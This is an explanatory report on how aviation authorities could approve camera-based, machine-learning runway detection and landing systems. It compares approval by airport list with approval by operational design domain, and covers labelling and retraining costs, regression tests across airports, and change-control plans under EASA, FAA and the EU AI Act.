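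The FAA already has a process, called a New Technology Demonstration, for equipment without established criteria. Vision systems that lack certification must pass this demonstration before the FAA will consider operational approval. The applicant can combine analysis, simulation and flights, and the FAA adjusts the scope to each project. The FAA's description of the process does not specify how many runways the demonstration must include, or whether the approval of a learned system should list specific airports or describe the kinds of airports it covers.

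## Approving a system by a list of airports or by a description of them

An authority could limit a camera-based landing system to named airports, or allow it at any airport with certain properties, such as a hard runway and visible markings. With a list, the developer tests the system at every airport on it. With a description, the developer tests a sample of the airports that fit and argues that the system will also work at the rest.

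Either a list or a description could include an airport that is absent from the training data. A list could include one where the developer tested the system but gathered no training images. A description could also include airports the developer never examined.

### What current rules allow

European rules leave room for such an approval, at least for a system that assists a pilot, but no authority appears to have granted one for a learned runway detector. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA concludes that existing certification rules "already offer an open framework" for AI. The general requirements for equipment and system safety still apply, but EASA expects that showing a learned system meets them will require new methods.

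For the first applications, EASA suggests setting terms project by project. It can write special conditions, which cover features the ordinary rules did not foresee, and certification review items, which record how the applicant will deal with a particular issue. Daedalean's traffic detector took this route, according to an old company roadmap. Daedalean applied for approval in December 2021, and in April 2022 EASA issued a review item and the FAA issued an issue paper, the American equivalent.

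As for evidence, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that an AI system should work safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggested that authorities ask applicants:

- where the limits of that domain are, and what the system should not be used for;
- how they selected and labelled their data, and whether the data are representative;
- how they verified that the model generalises, meaning that it works on data it did not learn from;
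- how they will detect a decline in performance or a change in the data once the system is in service.

If the declared domain includes unfamiliar airports, the evidence that the system generalises has to come from airports held out of training. EASA's list gives no minimum number of held-out airports, so the applicant and the authority would have to agree on a minimum.

The choice between a list and a description also depends on who is flying. EASA uses Level 1 for AI that supports a person, Level 2 for AI that acts under human oversight and Level 3 for AI that operates with little or no human intervention. Guidance on a pilot's display would fit Level 1, where EASA expects no change to the certification rules. An aircraft that lands with no pilot in the loop would fit Level 3, for which EASA has published only draft guidance.

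### Guidance and standards in late 2026

EASA's concept paper distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how a developer can derive the ODD from the operational domain, and demonstrates the method on collision avoidance. The developer first describes the intended operation and the system's operational domain, then divides the system into functions, and from these derives the learned component's ODD. For a landing system, "daytime landings on paved runways" could belong to the operational domain, and a range of image brightness could belong to the detector's ODD.

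The concept paper's worked examples also include a visual landing system from EASA's joint project with Daedalean. EASA cautions that it did not intend the examples to be complete or to meet every objective, so this one can help a developer interpret the guidance but is not a template for approval.

EASA has since started to turn the guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the European Union's AI Act, which affects civil aviation mainly through the sector's own legislation (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*), and its subjects include the operational domain (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses and that a second proposal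 will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The FAA published its Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance in 2024, according to AIN. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a rule that an applicant can show compliance with.

The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, for developing and assuring aviation products that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The draft covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop changing before they enter service. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it goes no higher than assurance level C. It would therefore cover Daedalean's guidance for a pilot's display, which is level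 C, but not emergency automatic landing, which Daedalean's roadmap puts at level B, or landing with no pilot in the loop, which Balduzzi and colleagues put at level A.

| Document | Position in late 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Guidance that EASA can apply to a project |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 (adds Level 3) | Draft of June 2026; comments closed 12 August | None yet |
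| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed; responses awaited | None yet |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | A plan |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | None yet |

The joint standard is behind schedule. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is planned for June 2027.

### Two published descriptions

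Balduzzi and colleagues wrote an ODD for Daedalean's system, and Bougacha and colleagues wrote one for LARD 2.0. Both are practical examples of how airports can be described.

| Property | Daedalean's system | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from threshold | 3,704 to 556 m (2 to 0.3 nautical miles) | 6,000 to 280 m |
| Approach angle | 2.5 to 8 degrees | 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, to a point 305 m beyond the threshold |
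| Surface | Hard and fairly maintained | Not stated |
| Markings | Visible centreline and number | Threshold stripes |
| Database entry | Required | Not part of the ODD |
| Light and weather | Day, sun more than 5 degrees up, visibility above 4 km | Optimal weather |
| Airports | Any that fit | Major commercial airports |

The two descriptions cover different runways. A small visual runway with a number and a centreline but no stripes fits Daedalean's description but not LARD 2.0's. Daedalean's limits also allow London City's steep approach, which exceeds the LARD 2.0 limit when the aircraft is far from the runway.

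Most of these limits restrict the flight rather than the airport. In Daedalean's description, only the requirements on surface, markings and the database exclude any airports. Neither description covers the surrounding land, the colour of the pavement or whether there is a parallel runway. Both were written to define a technical task, and an authority using one to decide where aircraft may land would probably have to add such properties.

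Separate limits can also permit difficult combinations of conditions. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which haze reduces an object's contrast to 5 per cent of its original value. With 4 kilometres of visibility, a runway keeps only about 6 per cent of its contrast when seen from two nautical miles, compared with 66 per cent from 0.3 nautical miles. The runway would be barely distinguishable from two nautical miles, even though that case is just inside Daedalean's limits on both distance and visibility.

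### From a description to requirements on images

A network receives pixels, so a developer needs to know what each limit of the ODD means in an image. Cappi and colleagues (2024) describe a method for this in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, with the first LARD collection as their example. They define one ODD for the system and another for its images, and translate the system's limits into image properties. These properties become data quality requirements that a developer can check the dataset against.

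The distance limit of LARD 2.0 shows why the translation is useful. Bougacha and colleagues divided the approach into three segments and planned ten images of each runway in each segment, at random distances. Counted by distance, the coverage looks even. Counted by width in the image, it is lopsided:

| Segment | Width of a 45 m runway in the image | Share of planned images |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | 7 to 9 px | One third |
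| 4,500 to 2,500 m | 9 to 16 px | One third |
| 2,500 to 280 m | 16 to 143 px | One third |

Only about 4 per cent of the planned images would show the runway more than 72 pixels wide, although such widths make up half the range. Requiring a minimum number of images in each band of widths would reveal this gap.

Other limits are harder to translate. LARD 2.0 requires threshold stripes, but from 6,000 metres each stripe is a quarter of a pixel wide and less than half a pixel high, so nobody could confirm from the image that the runway has them. The developer would have to check a closer image or the airport's records, and the network would have to recognise the runway without seeing the stripes.

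### More combinations than airports

Suppose a description uses eight properties: runway width, markings, pavement, wear, ground cover, terrain, nearby runways and season. If each has four possible values, the number of combinations is

4⁸ = 65,536

A developer who recorded 300 airports once each would cover at most 300 combinations, or 0.5 per cent of the total. Recording every airport in all four seasons would raise this to 1,200, or just under 2 per cent. Many of the missing combinations don't exist, such as a worn grass strip with precision markings, but those that do exist far outnumber the recordings.

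The gap matters less if errors depend on only a few properties at a time. For example, if the network fails on worn paint on pale concrete whatever the terrain and season, the developer needs examples of that pair, and the other six properties can vary freely. The table shows how many such combinations 300 airports would cover, assuming for simplicity that all values are equally common and independent.

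| Properties that interact | Possible combinations | Share found among 300 airports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 448 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 3,584 | 99% |
| 4 | 17,920 | 69% |
| All 8 | 65,536 | 0.5% |

Whether a description can work therefore depends largely on how many properties must combine to cause a failure. No published test of a runway detector settles this. Real airports would also cover fewer groups than the table suggests, because their properties are correlated. Desert airports rarely have snow, for example, and narrow runways rarely have precision markings. A single example of a group is also weak evidence, and each group of three properties would appear at only about five of the 300 airports.

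### Airports that match on paper

Two airports can have the same value for every listed property and still look different. For example, two asphalt runways could both be 45 metres wide, with precision markings and moderate wear, in flat green farmland with no parallel runway. One of them could also have a straight canal beside it and a strip of new black asphalt down the middle. Both runways would fit the same description, but the strip could make Daedalean's system overestimate the distance to the runway by half.

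Eight properties with four values each carry 16 bits of information. The small colour crop that Daedalean's extractor receives takes up 393,216 bits at the usual 8 bits per colour channel. Most of that detail should make no difference to a good network, but the developer doesn't know in advance which parts matter.

The ODD of Daedalean's system gave no reason to expect that the extractor would do so much worse at Brno than at Buochs.

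Adding properties to the description makes the airports that fit it more alike, but leaves more combinations of properties without examples. Two more properties with four values each would bring the number of combinations above one million. A description detailed enough to guarantee that the network processes any two matching airports in the same way might fit only one airport, in which case approving a system by description would be equivalent to approving it by a list.

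### The case for each

A list of airports lets the developer test the system everywhere people will use it. The tests reveal which airports are difficult, such as Brno, and the developer can leave those off the list. The authority can examine the results for each runway, and a short list makes it practical to survey every width, slope and threshold carefully.

A longer list of airports requires more testing. For automatic landing on difficult terrain, the FAA can expect 21 landings. Flying that many in two runway directions at each of the nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus aircraft use would take about 168,000 approaches. The developer would also have to keep the list up to date, which would mean reassessing about four runways a week if 1,000 listed runways each changed visibly once every five years.

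A system approved for a list of airports still has to generalise. If it was tested at an airport in June, it must also work there in January, after repainting and in low sun. It would also be unavailable if an aircraft had to divert to an unlisted airport, and small airports with little traffic would probably be the last added to the list.

A description scales much better than a list because a new airport that fits it is eligible at once. Ordinary repainting need not affect an airport's status if the description allows for a range of wear. To write the description, the developer must also find out which properties affect the network, which a long list of successful tests may not reveal.

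The weakness of approving a system by a description of airports is that the evidence applies to the group as a whole, not to each airport in it. If the system failed at 1 per cent of 4,000 eligible airports, it would fail at 40 of them, and nobody would know which 40. A pilot with a clear view of the runway could probably cope with such a failure, but an autonomous aircraft could not.

### Eligibility first, then a check at the airport

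An authority could also combine the two, using a description to decide which airports are eligible and a check at each one before normal use. The check could have four steps:

1. The operator compares the airport's published data with the description and confirms the runway's width, slope and threshold coordinates.
2. The developer runs the network on images of that runway, from recorded flights or a simulator it has validated, and measures the errors and the monitor's rejections.
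3. Crews fly trial approaches with the system running but not guiding the aircraft, and the operator compares its output with an independent position.
4. The operator adds the runway to its list, with an expiry date and a rule for suspending it after resurfacing, new markings or construction.

This arrangement fits the two kinds of approval that authorities already give. The airworthiness approval could contain the description and the evidence of generalisation, and the operational approval could contain the list. European operators must already identify risks and check that their countermeasures work whenever they change their operations. EASA considers this framework suitable for introducing AI, although some of the supporting guidance will need revision.

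Trial approaches are good at identifying runways where the system fails often but poor at identifying those where it fails rarely. The table assumes 20 approaches in independently varying conditions.

| Share of approaches on which the system fails at this runway | Chance that 20 approaches reveal it |
|---|---|
| 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |

The check would therefore catch many of the problems that come from the place itself, such as a wrong database width, a misleading strip of asphalt or a skyline that the network mistakes for the horizon, because these recur on most approaches. It would miss most rare failures. To limit those, the developer would still need evidence from many other airports, so the check can supplement the evidence behind a description but not replace it.

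The approval could also allow the system to be used only in an emergency at an airport that fits the description but has not been checked. A pilot who has lost other means of landing may be better off with guidance that has probably been adequate at similar runways. The display would have to make the airport's status clear before the pilot chose it.

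## Adding an airport: data, retraining and approval of the change

Suppose an operator wants to use a system like Daedalean's at an airport where the developer has never collected images. The runway is 45 metres wide, made of pale concrete and surrounded by semi-desert. If the existing network works there, the developer only has to add the runway to the database. If it doesn't, the developer may have to collect images, train a new version of the network and show that the new version still works at every airport already approved.

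### From the request to the trial approaches

The developer first checks whether the airport fits the operational design domain. This desert airport does, because it has a hard surface, visible markings and surveyed dimensions. The developer then compares it with the training data, looking at both the location and conditions such as the sun's position and whether the runway lights are on. Daedalean's data had no desert scenes, so the airport is eligible but unlike anything the network was trained on.

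Crews then fly trial approaches with the existing network. Daedalean did something similar in Florida in March 2021. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) describes a video that shows eight landings in one day and labels each runway "trained" or "untrained".

If the errors are acceptable, the network can stay as it is. If they are too large, their pattern can suggest the cause:

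| Error on the trial approaches | Possible cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and height wrong by the same percentage, approach angle correct | Wrong width in the database, or false edges on the pavement | Check the surveyed width |
| Approach angle wrong by a similar amount throughout | Wrong slope in the database, or a skyline mistaken for the horizon | Check the surveyed slope |
| No guidance although the runway is in plain view | Missed detection, or a parallel runway | Inspect the detector's boxes |
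| Errors that change with the light or time of day | Conditions missing from the training data | Collect more images |

Retraining can't correct a wrong database entry. If the database lists the wrong width for a runway, retraining could hide the error by teaching the network to compensate for it at that runway.

### Three hours of labelling for each approach

Balduzzi and colleagues report that a trained person needs about 20 seconds to label one image, so labelling the 540 images of a 90-second approach takes about three hours. Each label can train both the detector and the extractor.

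At this rate, the 25 training approaches to runway 10 at Sebastian would produce 13,500 images and take 75 hours to label. Flying them would take less than four hours at the pace of Daedalean's Florida flights, about nine minutes per approach.

The same amount of labelling for each of the roughly 980 runways in LARD 2.0 would take 73,500 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is only an illustration, because no source establishes that a runway needs 25 approaches. For comparison, labelling all of Daedalean's 200,000 real images would take about 1,100 hours.

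Labelling fewer images would help most. Daedalean's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images. If the developer labelled one image in 18, labelling an approach would take ten minutes, and labelling all 980 runways would take about 4,100 hours. Chigot and colleagues used only about 53 real images per training airport. Their GPS-based labels also avoided most of the manual work, but these labels can be wrong when the equipment is poorly calibrated or clouds hide the runway.

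Wrong labels are particularly harmful if they are all wrong in the same way. If people consistently draw the runway's edge a metre too far out, the network learns to do the same, and testing it against their labels won't reveal the error. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing labels with independent data such as satellite-navigation tracks.

Daedalean also separates the people who label images from those who use them. The development team inspects a small random sample of each batch and can accept or reject the whole batch, but it may not correct individual labels. If 1 per cent of the labels in a batch are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one wrong label, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance.

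The developer also has to reserve some approaches for testing before anyone studies them. Daedalean marks test recordings right after collection and leaves them unlabelled until the final check.

### How many approaches are enough

None of the runway studies described so far measures how accuracy changes as a developer adds approaches at one airport. The closest evidence is a small experiment by Lindén and colleagues, who used ten videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta. They took one image per second, trained a detector on seven landings, validated it on two and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this ten times with different divisions of the videos.

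The average detection score was 78.5 out of 100, so seven landings were enough for fairly good detection on another landing at the same airport. The experiment doesn't show whether three would have been enough, or how many an extractor would need to estimate the aircraft's pose.

The effect of adding more airports is also uncertain, because Chigot and colleagues increased the number of airports and the number of images together.

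A developer could measure both effects by changing one number at a time. For the new desert airport, the developer would train versions with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 25 approaches from that airport and test them all on the same reserved approaches. Some of the test approaches should come from another season, since 25 approaches flown in one week might add little beyond the first few.

### What synthetic images can replace

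Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours to render up to about 30,000 images from each source. Once they had corrected the runway coordinates, software labelled all the images in a few minutes. At that rendering rate, 13,500 images of one runway would take about 7 to 18 hours, compared with 75 hours to label the same number of real images by hand.

Synthetic images of the new airport could show unusual approach angles, sun positions and, with a suitable simulator, night lighting, but not paint or repairs newer than the photographs used to make the scenery. Daedalean can also build scenes from its own survey flights, using software that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes from overlapping photographs. A single survey could therefore capture the runway's current surface, and the developer could render it from many positions.

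Studies disagree on how much real data would still be necessary. At Skavsta, training on synthetic images before real ones raised the average score to 79.5, but this gain was not statistically significant. Lindén and colleagues conclude that developers will always need real images for the last stage of training. Chigot and colleagues' results cast some doubt on whether real images are always necessary, because their detector trained only on synthetic runways did about as well at eight unseen airports as the one trained only on real runways.

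Neither study tested whether synthetic images of a specific new airport could substitute for flying there. Researchers could measure how much such images help by adding synthetic images of Chigot and colleagues' eight test airports to the synthetic training set and testing on the same real photographs.

### Why retraining affects every airport

A network uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for images from every airport, so changing them to reduce errors at the desert airport can increase errors elsewhere.

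For a small training step, this effect has a simple formula. Let E_new be the error on images of the new airport and E_old the error on images of an old one. The gradient ∇E lists how quickly an error would grow if each weight increased. If a training step moves the weights against the gradient of E_new, with step size η, the old airport's error changes by approximately

ΔE_old ≈ −η × (∇E_old · ∇E_new)

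The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training on the new airport improves the model's performance at the old one if the sum is positive and worsens it if the sum is negative.

Sand and concrete are almost equally bright, so a network retrained on data from a desert airport might learn to rely less on brightness to find the runway's edges. Brightness may have been its best cue at an airport it was already trained on, with dark asphalt and snow.

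Retraining a network could move its failures from one runway to another, even if the data is exactly the same. Balduzzi and colleagues note that networks trained from different random starting points perform equally well overall but fail in different cases.

The average error across airports may hide worse performance at one of them. Suppose a new version reduces the error in approach angle by 0.05 degrees at each of 49 airports and increases it by 1 degree at another. The average error over all 50 airports still falls by about 0.03 degrees, but a pilot landing at the fiftieth would receive much worse guidance.

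### A pass rule for every airport

To catch such cases, the developer can run a regression test, which checks that a new version still does what the old one did. For each approved airport, the developer keeps recordings never used for training and replays them through both versions. Because the images are identical, differences in weather or flight path can't explain a change in the results.

The pass rule might require all of the following at every airport, with limits chosen here only as an example:

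- On 95 per cent of accepted images, the error in approach angle is below 0.5 degrees.
- On no approach does the error exceed 1 degree for more than two seconds while the system continues to give guidance.
- The monitor rejects no more than 5 per cent of images.

The last condition stops a new version from passing just because its monitor rejects all the difficult images. The developer also has to recalculate the monitor's limit, since Daedalean bases it on the training images' scores and a new network produces different scores.

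A rule that no airport may get worse would be too strict. If two versions were equally good, about half the airports would look slightly worse by chance. Even a statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag six or seven of 130 airports. Fixed limits on the error avoid this problem, provided the developer sets them before seeing the results.

Replaying the recordings takes little computing time. Twenty approaches at each of 1,000 airports would produce 10.8 million images. Daedalean requires each extractor network to process an image in less than 5 milliseconds, so all four networks could process the full set in at most 60 hours on one computer, not counting the detector. Collecting the recordings, and replacing them when runways are resurfaced, would cost far more than replaying them.

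The recordings lose their value as a test if the developer uses a failure at an old airport to improve the next version. EASA warns in its concept paper that going back to change the data or the training may require a new test set.

For an autonomous aircraft, replaying recordings isn't enough, because the new version's guidance would steer the aircraft along a slightly different path and so change the images that follow. The recordings don't contain those images, so the developer would also need a simulator or new flights.

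### Retrain, fine-tune or keep the network

The developer has three main ways to add the airport:

| Method | What changes | Possible effect at old airports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the network and add a database entry | One runway's coordinates, width and slope | None, if the other entries stay the same |
| Fine-tune the approved network on new images | Some or all of the weights, starting from their approved values | Better or worse results anywhere |
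| Retrain from the beginning on old and new images | All the weights | Better or worse results anywhere, with new failure cases |

Fine-tuning takes less computing time than full retraining and usually changes the weights less, but even small changes in the weights can cause large changes in the output. If the developer fine-tunes only on the desert airport, the network may lose some of what it learned from the other airports, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Including images of the old airports in the fine-tuning reduces this risk, but the developer still has to test the network on every old airport.

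The developer could also train a separate network for the desert airport and load it only there, which would leave the results at other airports unchanged. However, the system would have to select the right network before each approach, and misidentifying the airport would then affect the choice of network as well as the database entry.

Keeping the approved network is the simplest choice if the trial approaches went well. It is also the only one of these methods whose effect an engineer can calculate in advance, because the formulas that use the runway's width and slope are known.

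### Major and minor design changes

An authority approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and the holder has to classify any later change as minor or major. In the United States, section 21.93 of the aviation rules defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. According to eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, almost every other change is major. These terms are separate from the "minor" and "major" used to grade failures.

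EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* explains that rule 21.A.91 likewise requires a classification for every change to a type certificate. Equipment approved separately under a European technical standard order has its own rule for design changes, 21.A.611. The approval route for a new network could therefore depend on whether the authority approved the landing system as part of the aircraft or as a separate product.

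New weights would be hard to classify as a minor change without strong evidence, because they can change the system's reliability at every airport even if the camera, computer and program code stay the same. Under UK CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*, those classifying a change should also consider its effects on other disciplines. For a landing system, a software change could affect the pilot's procedures and the list of approved airports.

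A regression test could support the argument for a minor change, although 20 approaches per airport would miss most rare failures.

Operators routinely load new navigation data without seeking new approval of the aircraft's design, because the design already includes a database whose contents change. They could add the desert runway's width and coordinates in the same way, although they might still need operational approval to use the system there.

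Model weights differ from ordinary navigation data, although both are stored as numbers, because nobody can check a single weight against the world the way a surveyor can check a runway's width. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) consider existing standards, including DO-178 for software and DO-200B for aeronautical data, insufficient for AI-based systems.

EASA's concept paper sets objectives for checking a trained model, and a retrained version would presumably have to meet them again. The developer tests the model's performance, its stability when the input changes slightly, and its behaviour in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. The developer should also analyse how sensitive training is to changes in the data or the random starting point. Even converting or compressing a finished network for the aircraft's computer requires a check that its behaviour has not deteriorated.

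The draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324 covers only frozen models, so it would not cover a system that kept learning from each landing. A developer could still train a new version on the ground, freeze it and submit it for approval.

### Approving future changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a way to avoid a full review of every new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

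An FDA plan has three parts, which could be adapted to a landing system:

| Part of the plan | Possible content for a landing system |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | New weights to add airports within the existing operational design domain, with the same camera and network design |
| Modification protocol | Rules for collecting and labelling images, reserving test approaches, retesting every airport and limiting repeated attempts |
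| Impact assessment | The risks at new and old airports, and how the tests and the in-flight monitor reduce them |

Under a related provision, Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, changes that a provider has specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications of a high-risk system that continues to learn in use. But this doesn't automatically give aviation a similar process. EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response to another part of the Act, Chapter III, Section 2, which sets the requirements for high-risk systems.

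An aviation plan would also have to connect the two kinds of approval. An airline might install a new version on half its fleet in March and on the rest in June. If only the new version had passed at the desert airport, aircraft still running the old version could not use the system there. The operator's list would need to name the software version as well as the runway, and pilots would need to know which version their aircraft had.

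Frequent updates also give harmful changes more chances to pass the tests. Suppose this happens in 2 per cent of updates, however many airports each one adds. With monthly updates, the chance of at least one such change in a year is about 22 per cent. With two larger updates a year, it is about 4 per cent. Adding airports in batches would be safer, although the desert airport might have to wait several months.

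The plan would also need a way to withdraw a faulty version. Returning to the previous version would restore the known behaviour at the old airports, but the system could no longer be used at the desert airport if that version had never passed testing there. The developer would have to keep the matching database and monitor limits for each version, because restoring only the weights could create a combination that nobody had tested.

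An authority might accept such a plan sooner for guidance on a pilot's display than for an aircraft without a pilot, where it would have to rely on the regression test to find dangerous errors before they affected passengers. The authority could at first review the results of each update itself, and let the developer approve later releases only if the tests had reliably predicted performance in service.
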